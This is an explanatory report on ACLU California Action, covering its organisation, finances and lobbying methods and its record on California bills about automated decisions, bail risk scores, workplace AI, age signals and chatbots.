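# ACLU California Action and California AI legislation

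## What ACLU California Action is and how it takes positions on bills

ACLU California Action is the lobbying organisation of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in California. From an office in Sacramento, the state capital, its staff propose bills, argue for or against bills that other people have proposed, and publish scores of how legislators voted. Three regional ACLU organisations, known as affiliates, jointly formed it: the ACLU of Northern California, the ACLU of Southern California, and the ACLU of San Diego and Imperial Counties. (California Civil Liberties Advocacy, a name that turns up in some lists of a bill's supporters, is a different organisation.)

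The ACLU is better known for suing than for lobbying. It does both, according to the ACLU of Southern California's *Legislation*, because courts have grown more political and because lobbyists can stop or amend a bad bill before it becomes a law that has to be challenged in court. ACLU California Action (2025) divides its work into eight issue areas, one of which is technology. The news organisation CalMatters counted more than 50 bills to regulate artificial intelligence in the two-year legislative session that began in December 2024.

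### From joint office to separate organisation

According to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU California Action*, the affiliates set up a joint legislative office in the mid-1960s to speak with one voice in the Capitol. The office later became the Center for Advocacy and Policy. Around the end of 2014, it expanded and hired Kevin Baker, then deputy chief counsel to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, as legislative director. In the announcement from the ACLU of San Diego and Imperial Counties, Baker promised "special emphasis" on privacy, police practices and racial justice.

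The affiliates incorporated the present organisation in 2020. The lobbyists had worked for the ACLU of Northern California, which paid the costs and collected the other affiliates' shares. *Your Request for Advice* (2021), a letter from the California Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's lobbying regulator, sets out the plan under which they moved to the new organisation on April 1, 2021. The organisation launched publicly that October and named Carlos Marquez as its first executive director (ACLU California Action, 2021).

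ACLU California Action is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation in the federal tax code. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only within limits and may never campaign for or against a candidate, but it can offer donors a tax deduction, which a 501(c)(4) cannot. ACLU California Action still does not endorse candidates or give them money, according to its *About the Scorecard*.

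The tax status was not new to the ACLU in California, though, since each affiliate already consisted of a 501(c)(3) foundation and a 501(c)(4) "union". The affiliates told the regulator that they wanted a single governing structure for work they already did together. The change also simplified disclosure. The regulator advised that only ACLU California Action had to register and report as an employer of lobbyists, since the affiliates' dues did not count as lobbying payments. An affiliate has to file its own report only if it spends separately on lobbying, for instance because someone on its staff lobbies enough to qualify as a lobbyist.

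### Board, staff and money

The bylaws let each of the six ACLU entities (three foundations and three unions) put one of its own directors on the board, and the executive directors of the three unions are automatically members. All six entities must consent to changes to the articles of incorporation, a merger, dissolution or a transfer of substantial assets. This information comes from the organisation's Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt groups file, as republished by the data site Siviq. The form does not list positions on bills among the decisions that need the consent of all six.

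As of May 2026, ACLU California Action's *About Us* listed eight board members and twelve staff. David Trujillo is executive director. Six people cover legislation on all the ACLU's issues, including prisons and chatbots: Alicia Benavidez, who directs legislative affairs; four legislative advocates (Marshal Arnwine Jr., Symphoni Barbee, Aubrey Rodríguez and Zeenat Yahya); and a legislative attorney, George Parampathu.

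ACLU California Action's finances have tightened. According to ProPublica's *Aclu California Action* page, its revenue peaked at $4.2 million in the year to March 2023 and fell to $3.39 million in the year to March 2025, when its expenses were $4.18 million. It ended that year with $1.41 million in net assets, of which donors had restricted about $990,000. Nearly all its income is contributions, and much of it comes from within the ACLU. Cause IQ's *ACLU California Action* profile lists one grant of $2.6 million from the Northern California affiliate. In the year to March 2025, the organisation also reported $106,879 in political spending on polling, ballot-measure consulting and related work.

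That tax return doesn't list lobbying separately. The organisation reports it quarterly to the state, which publishes the reports in a database called Cal-Access. Its total budget still limits how much it can spend on lobbying. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, by CalMatters' count, more than ACLU California Action spent on everything in its last reported year. All interests together spent nearly $420 million on lobbying in California in the first nine months of 2025, according to LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million*.

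### The Technology and Civil Liberties Program

With so few lobbyists, ACLU California Action has to get most of its specialist knowledge from elsewhere. For technology, its main source is the Technology and Civil Liberties Program of the ACLU of Northern California, whose lawyers and policy staff work on privacy, surveillance and online speech. Nicole Ozer was the program's director in January 2025. The affiliate, rather than the lobbying organisation, employs the program's staff.

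Its work reaches the Capitol in several ways. The ACLU of Northern California says it publishes reports and position papers alongside its lawsuits, and a lobbyist can give these to a committee. ACLU staff also help legislators draft bills, according to the affiliate's *Legislation* page, and a lawyer who has litigated a question can help shape a definition or a remedy at that stage. The specialists also come to Sacramento themselves. At a press event on the Capitol steps on January 21, 2025, ACLU California Action (2025) offered reporters interviews with Ozer and Duke Cooney, one of its own legislative advocates. Older laws in the program's field range from CalECPA (2015), which requires a warrant for electronic communications, to AB 1215 (2019), which kept face recognition out of police body cameras for three years.

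### How a bill moves, and where an advocate can act

Every California bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it. Many also have a sponsor, an outside organisation that proposes the bill and works to get it passed. Sponsoring a bill is the biggest commitment an advocacy group can make to it, because the sponsor usually supplies the draft, the witnesses and the answers to hostile questions. ACLU California Action chooses the bills it sponsors as a yearly agenda. *New Legislature, New Agenda* (2023), an email to its supporters, called amending the state constitution critical to that year's plans.

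A group commits less when it takes a position on someone else's bill. It can support the bill, support it if the author amends it, stay neutral, or oppose it. It can also take an "oppose unless amended" position, which formally opposes the bill as written and names the changes that would end the opposition. This is often the most useful position for a small organisation because it gives the bill's author something to negotiate with.

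After a bill is introduced, a rules committee sends it to one or more policy committees. Technology bills in the Assembly usually go to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose 2025 list included AB 1018, on automated decision systems (software whose score or recommendation assists or replaces human judgment about people). A bill that creates new grounds for a lawsuit normally goes to a judiciary committee as well. Committee staff write an analysis that lists the organisations for and against the bill, so it matters that letters are sent on time. The lobbyists then testify. On January 13, 2026, Aubrey Rodríguez spoke on three bills in Public Safety and George Parampathu spoke on a fourth in Judiciary, according to CalMatters' *American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)* page.

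Most bargaining over the text happens at this stage, and a bill can also die here without a vote. If it lacks support, its author can cancel the hearing so that members don't have to vote against it. AB 1760, a consumer privacy bill, died in its policy committee. The ACLU of Southern California lists the ACLU as a co-sponsor of that bill, along with a large coalition.

A bill that costs the state money goes next to an appropriations committee. The committee puts the more expensive bills on its "suspense file" and takes them up together at one hearing, where the chair announces which will advance. The others stay on the file. For example, the tracker kept by SCAG (2026), a Southern California planning body, lists the housing bill AB 6 as "Failed Deadline", with the suspense file as its last location. AB 410, which would have required a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, also stalled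 in appropriations in 2025. The trade group CCIA reported that Senate Appropriations did not vote it out before the deadline. This outcome suits a bill's opponents because the stated reason is cost and no legislator goes on record against the idea.

Both bills stalled in the first year of the two-year session but could resume in the second. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, noted that several digital-rights bills resumed this way in 2026. A bill still stalled at the end of the second year dies.

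An ordinary bill needs a majority of all members to pass on the floor (41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate), so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A member can also have a bill moved to the inactive file, a list of bills set aside before their floor vote. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) shows that on August 31, 2026, the last day for passing bills, SB 569, on bikeways, was moved to the inactive file at the request of Assembly Member Aguiar-Curry. The bill had passed the Senate and all its Assembly committees, but it ended without a floor vote there.

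The second house repeats the sequence. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote again to accept the changes. The University of San Diego's *2025 Children's Legislative Report Card* calls this the "concurrence vote." The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. Advocates write to the governor too, and their letters matter because the legislature rarely overrides a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. LAist reports that the usual reasons for a veto are redundancy and cost, and that the governor also blocks bills that are controversial or that powerful interests oppose. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work that the digital-rights group EFF had supported.

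How often bills pass overall matters when judging any lobbyist's record. Legislators introduced 2,397 bills in 2025, and roughly six in ten did not reach the governor. He signed 794 of the 917 that did, according to Disability Rights California's *2025 End of Session Wrap Up*.

ACLU California Action reports that it reviewed all 2,776 bills in one year, monitored 659, supported 120 and opposed 54. It sponsored 16, of which nine became law, and it counts 43 of the 54 it opposed as bills it defeated or whose problems it resolved. These figures appear in its tax return for the year to March 2025, but the same text was in the return for the year to March 2023, so they describe an earlier session. The nine laws from 16 sponsored bills are better evidence of influence than the 43 opposed bills, because most bills fail anyway and the 43 include both bills that died and bills that passed after amendment.

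Tracing the position on a single bill also requires care. CalMatters' database has entries for 2015 to 2018 and from 2023 on. It groups more than fifty spellings and entities under "ACLU", including the separate affiliates, a few joint entries with other organisations, and the misspelling "ACLU Cal Auction". In one entry, "ACLU California Action (unless amended)", someone evidently typed part of the position into the name. An "Against" in the database can therefore leave out an offer to drop the opposition if the bill is amended, so the committee analysis or the letter itself is more reliable.

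### What the ACLU asks of a technology bill

The organisation says its general test is a bill's impact on civil liberties and civil rights. For technology bills, that test amounts in practice to five questions.

One question about a bill is whether it restricts speech or makes people give up their anonymity to speak or read. A duty to remove certain posts raises concerns about speech. Age checks raise concerns about anonymity, because a website cannot identify children without also checking adults. AB 1043, under which app stores and operating systems tell apps a user's age bracket, raises similar questions.

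ACLU California Action considers whether a bill expands the government's power to watch people. CalMatters' table lists the ACLU as opposing SB 260, on drones, and SB 691, on body-worn cameras. A bill's purpose matters little to this question, because footage collected for one reason remains available for others.

One question about a bill is whether it guards against discrimination. Software that ranks tenants or job applicants can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it, and the people it rejects seldom see enough cases to notice this.

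Does it give due process, meaning notice that a system made or shaped a decision, an explanation, and a real chance to contest it?

A private right of action is a provision that lets an injured person sue. Without one, a law is enforced only as far as the attorney general or an agency has time to enforce it. Businesses tend to fight this provision hardest because of the cost of class actions, and a bill's author who is short of votes is often tempted to drop it.

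A bill can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A ban on deceptive election videos protects voters but also restricts speech. A strict audit of an automated system may require collecting data on race that a privacy advocate would prefer no one had.

### Scorecards and recaps

The organisation also grades legislators each year. Its scorecard counts only the final floor vote in each house on bills that ACLU California Action officially sponsored. An abstention counts as a no vote, but an absence does not count against a member.

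ACLU California Action's *2023 State Legislative Scorecard* (2024) gives a percentage for every legislator but does not name the bills, so readers cannot tell whether any of them concerned technology. The percentages suggest that there were eleven scored votes in the Assembly and four in the Senate, because almost every Assembly score is a multiple of one-eleventh (9, 18, 27 percent and so on) and almost every Senate score is a multiple of one-quarter. If so, at least seven of the bills scored in the Assembly had no scored vote in the Senate.

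The Senate scores are based on only four votes, so they don't distinguish well between senators. 28 of the 32 Senate Democrats got 100 percent. Democrats hold the majority, and what happens to a technology bill depends mostly on disagreements among them. The scores are also hard to compare across years. One Assembly member has 99 percent for 2021, which a dozen equally weighted votes cannot produce.

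The scorecard's larger gap is that it counts only final floor votes on bills the ACLU sponsored. It leaves out bills held on the suspense file or moved to the inactive file, because they never get that vote. A legislator can also write a surveillance bill that the ACLU opposes and keep a perfect score.

Recaps to supporters are selective in a different way. An email from the ACLU of Northern California about the 2021 session lists "a few of the victories", and the first three concern police decertification, community response to emergencies and criminal fees. EFF's yearly recaps are more useful for reconstructing what happened because they list defeats, such as the SB 7 veto, as well as wins.

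## Bills on automated decisions in work, housing, services and bail

### Bail: SB 10 and Proposition 25

In California, people who are arrested can often post bail to get out of jail before trial, and those who can't afford it may stay in jail. SB 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in August 2018, would have replaced money bail with pretrial risk assessments, statistical scores that estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Most people with low scores would have gone home, and judges could have held people with high scores.

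The three ACLU affiliates co-sponsored SB 10 but came out against it in August 2018, after late amendments. Their executive directors said jointly that it could not guarantee a substantial reduction in the number of people jailed before trial and did too little to address racial bias. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, then forced a referendum, Proposition 25. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters rejected the law, which kept money bail in place.

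The courts also still use the scores, according to *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), a letter from the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts. A 2019 law, SB 36, requires the council to report each year on how accurate each tool is by gender, race and ethnicity. Each tool must also be revalidated at least every three years.

The worry about bias rests partly on a 2016 ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. The company behind COMPAS did not publish its calculations, so defendants could not see what caused the difference. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) cites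 this case as a reason to regulate automated decisions generally. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon, tried to do so in three successive bills.

### AB 331 and AB 2930

AB 331 (2023) covered automated tools used in "consequential decisions", those that materially affect a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, education or health care. These decisions included risk assessments for pretrial hearings. Both the developer of a tool and the "deployer", the business or agency that uses it, would have had to write an annual impact assessment of what the tool does, how well it works and whom it may disadvantage. Deployers would also have had to tell people about the tool. If software alone made the decision, a person could have asked for another process where technically feasible.

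The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023) illustrates the risk of little human oversight with a Michigan system that wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Many had to pay heavy fines, declared bankruptcy or lost their homes. Fewer than 8 percent of the fraud charges held up on appeal.

AB 331 would also have created a private right of action, letting people sue from 2026. Nineteen business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. The committee names four supporters, including the state NAACP and Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group. It does not list ACLU California Action on either side. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2023.

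Bauer-Kahan returned the next year with AB 2930, which left out the right to sue and gave enforcement to public officials. Microsoft and the software company Workday supported it. Labor and consumer groups wanted changes first. They objected, among other things, that the bill applied only where a tool was the "controlling factor" in a decision, so a deployer could escape it by having an employee approve the software's recommendations without scrutiny. Bauer-Kahan changed the test to "substantial factor", meaning a factor capable of altering the outcome.

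Businesses also won changes to the bill. It first defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact. Google argued that this created a new kind of illegal discrimination that applied to software but not to people, and asked for the word "unlawful" instead. Bauer-Kahan made that change and exempted impact assessments sent to the state from public records requests. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), several groups that had wanted changes, including Consumer Reports and the Greenlining Institute, fully supported the bill after the recent amendments.

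ACLU California Action was on the committee's list of the bill's opponents for the July 2, 2024 hearing, along with Google, the health care company Kaiser Permanente and several banking and insurance associations. It seems to have begun opposing the bill that spring or early summer, since the Assembly committee's April list has no ACLU entry. The Senate analysis quotes no argument from the ACLU. It also doesn't list conditional positions separately, so the ACLU may have offered to drop its opposition if the bill was amended.

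The ACLU's reasons for opposing AB 2930 are hard to infer from the other opponents on that list. Insurers, banks and hospitals wanted exemptions because other laws already covered them. EFF opposed the bill because it thought a single set of standards could not suit so many kinds of decisions. The bill reached the Senate floor but went to the inactive file on August 31, 2024, and died there without a vote.

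### AB 1018 and a rejected applicant

TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness, and the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored AB 1018 (2025), a more ambitious bill. The following example shows how the version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025 would have worked for a woman applying for an apartment with a landlord that uses software to score prospective tenants.

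Before deciding, the landlord would have to tell her in plain language that it uses the software and name the product. The notice would list the personal characteristics the software considers and the sources of the data, and explain how the score affects the decision and whether a person will review it. She could then opt out of the software, with some exceptions.

If the landlord turned her down, it would have five days to send a second notice explaining the software's part in the decision. She could correct errors, such as an eviction that belonged to someone else, and would have 30 business days to appeal. She could not sue if the landlord ignored these requirements. Only the attorney general, the Civil Rights Department or a local prosecutor could bring a case, for a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

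Before she filled in a form, the developer would have had to test the software for accuracy and for disparate impacts (worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them), and hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. A landlord whose use of the software affected more than 6,000 people in three years would have needed its own independent audit.

Bauer-Kahan gave up several of these protections in July, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records:

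- The right to opt out went entirely.
- The first notice became a general one, with nothing specific to the applicant.
- Deployers no longer needed audits. The committee's staff noted that this gave up a beneficial layer of oversight.
- Developers' audits would not start until 2030, to give a market for auditors time to form.

Further amendments on September 5 removed generative AI from the bill. A landlord who used a large language model to judge applications might therefore not have been covered, even though the applicant would face much the same problem. The bill still included the explanation, the right to correct errors and the appeal.

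No ACLU organisation is among the supporters or opponents of AB 2930's successor on the committee's July list or the Senate floor list of September 8, and neither is EFF. They were the two civil liberties groups that had opposed AB 2930. California Civil Liberties Advocacy, an unrelated group with a similar name, is listed as a supporter on both.

### The arguments over AB 1018

The sponsors argued that automated systems already decide who gets housing, credit and care, and that some discriminate. They cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile, and health care software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. They proposed testing the tools before use and telling people about them afterwards.

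The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the duties to individuals, such as notices, opt-outs and appeals, did not belong in a bill about bias because testing could reduce discrimination without them. Testing can show that software treats two groups differently, but it does not help an applicant whose file contains someone else's eviction.

Lenders objected that federal law already requires them to explain a denial of credit and let the consumer dispute errors. They also said that letting applicants appeal to a person would mean manual underwriting, which the mortgage industry has not regularly used for nearly three decades. Bauer-Kahan responded by exempting many financial firms from the duties on developers.

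The Chamber's coalition also said that mandatory audits would give a monopoly to the few existing auditors, who had no agreed standards. That objection is now somewhat weaker. In 2026 California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised framework for AI audits, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

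Public agencies raised the largest cost objections. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) cites estimates that state agencies together might spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that local governments might spend as much again. The University of California's health system expected $42 million in one-time costs and about $24 million a year after that. The State Water Board feared that the bill's definition would cover Excel workbooks.

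These figures come from bodies that would have had to comply, and some of them are based on an earlier version of the bill. The estimate for state agencies still includes the cost of opt-outs, which Bauer-Kahan had removed in July. But the Water Board had some reason to worry, because the definition of an ADS excludes calculators and databases but could still cover a spreadsheet formula that ranks permit applications.

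The Judicial Council opposed AB 1018 unless Bauer-Kahan amended it to exempt the courts' own tools. It said that the nonprofits, universities and state governments that built pretrial risk assessments for public use had neither the money nor the motive to meet the bill's requirements. If they did not comply, courts could lose every such tool. State law also requires courts to use certain risk scores for people convicted of sex offences, so judges might have been unable to obey both laws.

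The council estimated that compliance would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. Doing the work by hand would cost less, $120 million to a little over $200 million, but defendants would wait longer in jail for bail decisions. The council also argued that SB 36 and similar laws already regulate these tools. Those laws cover how a tool performs across thousands of people. AB 1018 would have added rights for individual defendants, who are not helped by an accuracy report if the tool has their record wrong.

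### How AB 1018 ended

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 on June 2, 2025, and two Senate committees then passed it. On September 13, Senator Scott Wiener had the bill moved to the inactive file. CalMatters (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan had just announced she would hold it until 2026 to allow more talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

The bill became active again on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from the Orange County Business Council (OCBC), which opposed the bill, described the new version as substantially narrower. The Senate amended it again on August 28.

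AB 1018 never became law. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Automated decision systems*, lists the last action on August 30, when the Senate placed the bill in line for a final vote, and shows no such vote. On September 1, the day after the deadline, GovBuddy's tracker, *AB 1018* (2026), still listed the bill as having passed only the Assembly. The bill therefore never reached Newsom and died with the session.

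### Work: SB 7 and SB 947

Bills that dealt only with employers got further. SB 7 (2025), by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before introducing an automated decision system (ADS) that affected them, and to tell job applicants if they used one in hiring. It would have barred employers from relying "primarily" on an ADS to discipline or fire someone. Workers could have appealed to a person who had no part in the decision, and employers would have had to reinstate anyone who won an appeal against dismissal. Workers and their unions could have sued.

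The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a dispute between the Chamber of Commerce and the unions sponsoring the bill, and lists no ACLU organisation on either side. The Chamber agreed that software alone should not fire people, but it objected to the word "primarily". It said that some systems detect when a worker is not wearing protective gear, and that an employer would have to investigate independently before acting on the alert. It also considered an appeal unnecessary if a human had taken part in the original decision. The unions replied that an appeal guards against confirmation bias, because a manager who has seen the software's output may look only for evidence that supports it.

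Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He wrote that he shared the concern about misuse but that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools. He also objected to its limits on customer ratings because he thought ratings were a useful way to reward good employees.

McNerney's SB 947 (2026) followed the veto message closely. It dropped SB 7's advance notice, notice to job applicants and limits on customer ratings, but in practice it keeps much of what SB 7 required. It still bans employers from relying *solely* on an ADS to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely on one *primarily*, a human reviewer must investigate and corroborate the output.

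Most of what SB 947 drops from SB 7 concerns what a worker can do about a bad decision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes no appeal like the one in SB 7, and the bill leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Workers get a notice after the decision and can ask for the data behind it, but job applicants whom software screens out get neither the notice nor the data.

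SB 947 also restricts software that predicts what workers will do. One such product, Perceptryx, analyses staff surveys and personnel data to flag groups or locations where workers may be likely to unionise. The new law forbids employers to use an automated decision system to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls this provision unique, and also found no other state that bans firing people solely by software.

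There is little evidence on how often employers let AI make decisions about workers without human input. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by the job-search company ResumeBuilder in which 60 percent of managers used AI for decisions about raises, layoffs or firing, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. Business groups replied that the bill went well beyond such cases and covered low-risk uses by small firms.

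The committee's June 2026 list for SB 947 has no ACLU entry either, but that list is weak evidence because it is incomplete. It includes only five supporters and omits EFF, TechEquity Action and the bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, although all three signed a support letter quoted in the same document.

The Senate gave SB 947 final approval by 29 votes to 10 on August 31, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947*, and Newsom signed it on September 30. Labor leaders had by then told Newsom, who was expected to run for president, that their support would depend partly on nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed two that concerned health care workers, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

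Separate bills addressed workplace surveillance. AB 1651 (2022) would have limited electronic monitoring of workers and required employers to disclose it, but it did not pass. The narrower AB 1331 (2025) aimed to keep monitoring tools out of places such as bathrooms and changing rooms. Laws Newsom signed in autumn 2026 ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states, according to Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*.

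### The privacy agency's rules

While the legislature argued over AB 1018, the California Privacy Protection Agency was writing rules on the same subject. Proposition 24, a 2020 ballot measure, created the agency and gave it power to regulate automated decisions by businesses. The agency's March 2024 draft overlapped heavily with AB 2930. Under the draft, businesses that used automated technology for significant decisions would have to assess the risks, notify people beforehand and let them opt out.

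The agency's board narrowed the rules before adopting them in July 2025. Earlier drafts covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, but the final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The board also dropped proposed rules on behavioural advertising. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

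From that date, the woman applying for an apartment will have some of the rights that AB 1018 would have given her, if her landlord is large enough to be covered by the state's privacy act. The landlord must tell her about the software in advance and let her opt out or appeal to a person. But the rules do not apply if an employee who understands the score reviews it and has the authority to overrule it, even if that employee nearly always agrees with the software.

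## Bills on chatbots, age checks and election deepfakes

Most bills to protect children from chatbots and social media depend on knowing a user's age, which conflicts with anonymity. The conflict is greatest with age verification, which checks a user's claimed age, for example with an identity document or face scan.

### The case against age checks

Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the national ACLU, told The Verge in 2023 that age checks would "prevent adults from accessing content online as well" because children are so hard to identify online. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025) quotes the remark, but Venzke was talking about proposals around the country, not a California bill.

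EFF made a fuller case against age checks in a letter to the leaders of both houses of the California Legislature, *Concerns with Legislature's Approach to Young People's Online Safety* (2025). It argued that people who hand over an identity document or a face scan cannot know whether the website will store, sell or lose the data. A verification company used by TikTok, Uber and X had already exposed drivers' licences. Document checks also exclude Californians who have no ID, and face scans are less reliable for some racial groups and for transgender people. EFF added that people in dangerous situations speak more freely when they are anonymous.

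EFF also argued that minors have speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on violent video games for minors. EFF's view is that parents may limit what their children read, but the state may not do so for them. EFF said thousands of young people had told it what they gained from social media. Several said that online communities had taught them about abuse in their own lives or helped them feel less alone when their parents were unsupportive. These young people chose to respond, so their accounts don't show how common such experiences are.

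Age checks are also easy to evade, yet they collect data from everyone who complies. CNIL, France's privacy regulator, concluded in 2022 that users could get around every method then available, for instance by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. It noted that 23 percent of minors in the UK said they could bypass blocks.

Companies that sell age checks reply that they don't need to keep anyone's data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025) quotes their trade association, which said software on the user's own phone can estimate age from a selfie, with an average error of about a year and a half. Because of that error, websites would typically use it only to clear people who look several years older than 18, for example 23. A 19-year-old would need another method, and a 19-year-old without ID would still face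 the problem EFF described.

Child-safety groups give more weight to the harm that age checks might prevent. Children Now, an advocacy group, told legislators that youth mental health was in crisis and that technology made families' existing problems worse. Websites that don't verify age usually ask for a birth date instead, and a child can enter a false one on every new site.

### What the courts have allowed

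The ACLU's lawsuits produced the early rulings on this question. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down federal penalties for sending indecent material where minors were likely to see it, relying partly on a finding that websites had no effective way to check age. Congress then passed a narrower law, which the Court kept on hold in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) because filters installed by parents would restrict less speech and probably work better. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose.

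In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The national ACLU helped represent the challengers. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that states may require age verification to keep children away from sexually explicit content. The burden on adults is no longer enough by itself to defeat such a law. The ruling helps states much less in defending age checks for social media or chatbots, where minors have a right to see most of the content.

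Two California laws have tested that wider question without settling it. SB 976 (2024) bars social media companies from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and will require them to make a reasonable judgment about who is a minor. A federal district court found it too early to rule on the age provisions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, agreed in September 2025 and left most of the law in force, but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts from minors.

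The other law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022), required companies either to estimate their users' ages or to give every user the privacy protections meant for children. A district judge found in 2025 that both options probably violated the First Amendment. Estimating ages would require collecting private information, and treating everyone as a child could limit adults to material fit for children. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the whole act was an unconstitutional restriction on content, although courts have blocked parts of it.

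### AB 1043: a birth date instead of an ID check

AB 1043, by Assembly Member Buffy Wicks, is meant to give companies a user's age without requiring anyone to prove it. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Suppose a mother buys a phone for her 15-year-old daughter in 2027. During set-up, the operating system asks for the user's age or birth date, which the mother enters without having to prove it. The system places the girl in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When she downloads and opens an app, its developer must request her age signal from the operating system or app store. This signal gives her bracket but not her birth date.

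From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing her age range, including when she uses the same service on another device. This matters because some laws protect a child only if the company knows it is dealing with one. California's privacy act, for example, forbids a business from selling a 15-year-old's data without her consent, but only if the business has actual knowledge of her age. In *AB 1043 (Wicks)*, the analysis prepared for the Assembly's final vote, Salley (2025) noted that the signal could stop companies from avoiding responsibility by saying they had no way to know.

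The developer must disregard the signal if it has clear and convincing information that the girl is a different age. The companies are not liable if the signal is wrong because she borrowed her mother's phone. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

The phone passes on the age a user enters without checking it, so this is not age verification. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025) still listed "age verification" among the features that the year's child-safety bills would require. If a girl sets up her own phone with an adult's birth date, the phone will identify her as an adult. The system should still be harder to fool than an age box on each website, because legislators designed it so that users could not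 change the entry later.

The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, which co-sponsored the bill with Children Now, said this answered the privacy objection because a family would give an age once, to the device, instead of giving personal information to dozens of apps. The Source LGBT+ Center supported the bill for a similar reason. It had worried that other states' verification laws would cut young people off from information about their identities.

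Some of the strongest objections concerned provisions in early versions of the bill that Wicks later removed. One would have required children under 16 to get a parent's consent to download any app. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that an unsupportive or abusive parent could use this power to block apps about health or sexuality. Another would have required developers to help parents manage "age-appropriate" content. Oakland Privacy considered that term so subjective that it could lead to censorship of Judy Blume's novels about puberty. It also said that the cost of programming the parental controls would reduce the number of free apps. Wicks also took online services out of the definition of an "application".

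Technology companies supported the bill, though they had not supported similar measures in other states, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Hollywood studios opposed it at the last minute because families often share one streaming account with separate profiles for parents and children, and a signal from the device might not match the profile. The Assembly first passed the bill 76 to 0, and its final vote was 77 to 0. Common Sense Media welcomed the bill as a way to protect children from inappropriate material (*In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections*, 2025).

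The committee lists of supporters and opponents for April and July 2025 include no ACLU organisation. The July list includes California Civil Liberties Advocacy, which is not affiliated with the ACLU, as a supporter. Each list covers letters the committee received before one hearing, so it does not rule out a position taken later.

EFF still considers AB 1043 unconstitutional. It accepts that the law doesn't require age verification but expects the fines to push operating systems and app stores to check ages anyway. That is possible, although the version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025 protected manufacturers from liability for a wrong age signal if they had made a good-faith effort to comply. EFF also said the law blocks young people from lawful speech. After Wicks's amendments, AB 1043 itself required no blocking, but there is a risk that other laws will use the signal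 for that purpose.

### AB 1856 and the social media law

Wicks introduced AB 1856 in 2026 as a "clean-up" of AB 1043, but it would also have required browsers and websites to request and collect users' ages. This would have brought back much of what Wicks had removed the year before. In its opposition letter, *A.B. 1856* (2026), EFF called it premature to expand a system that had not yet taken effect or been tested in court.

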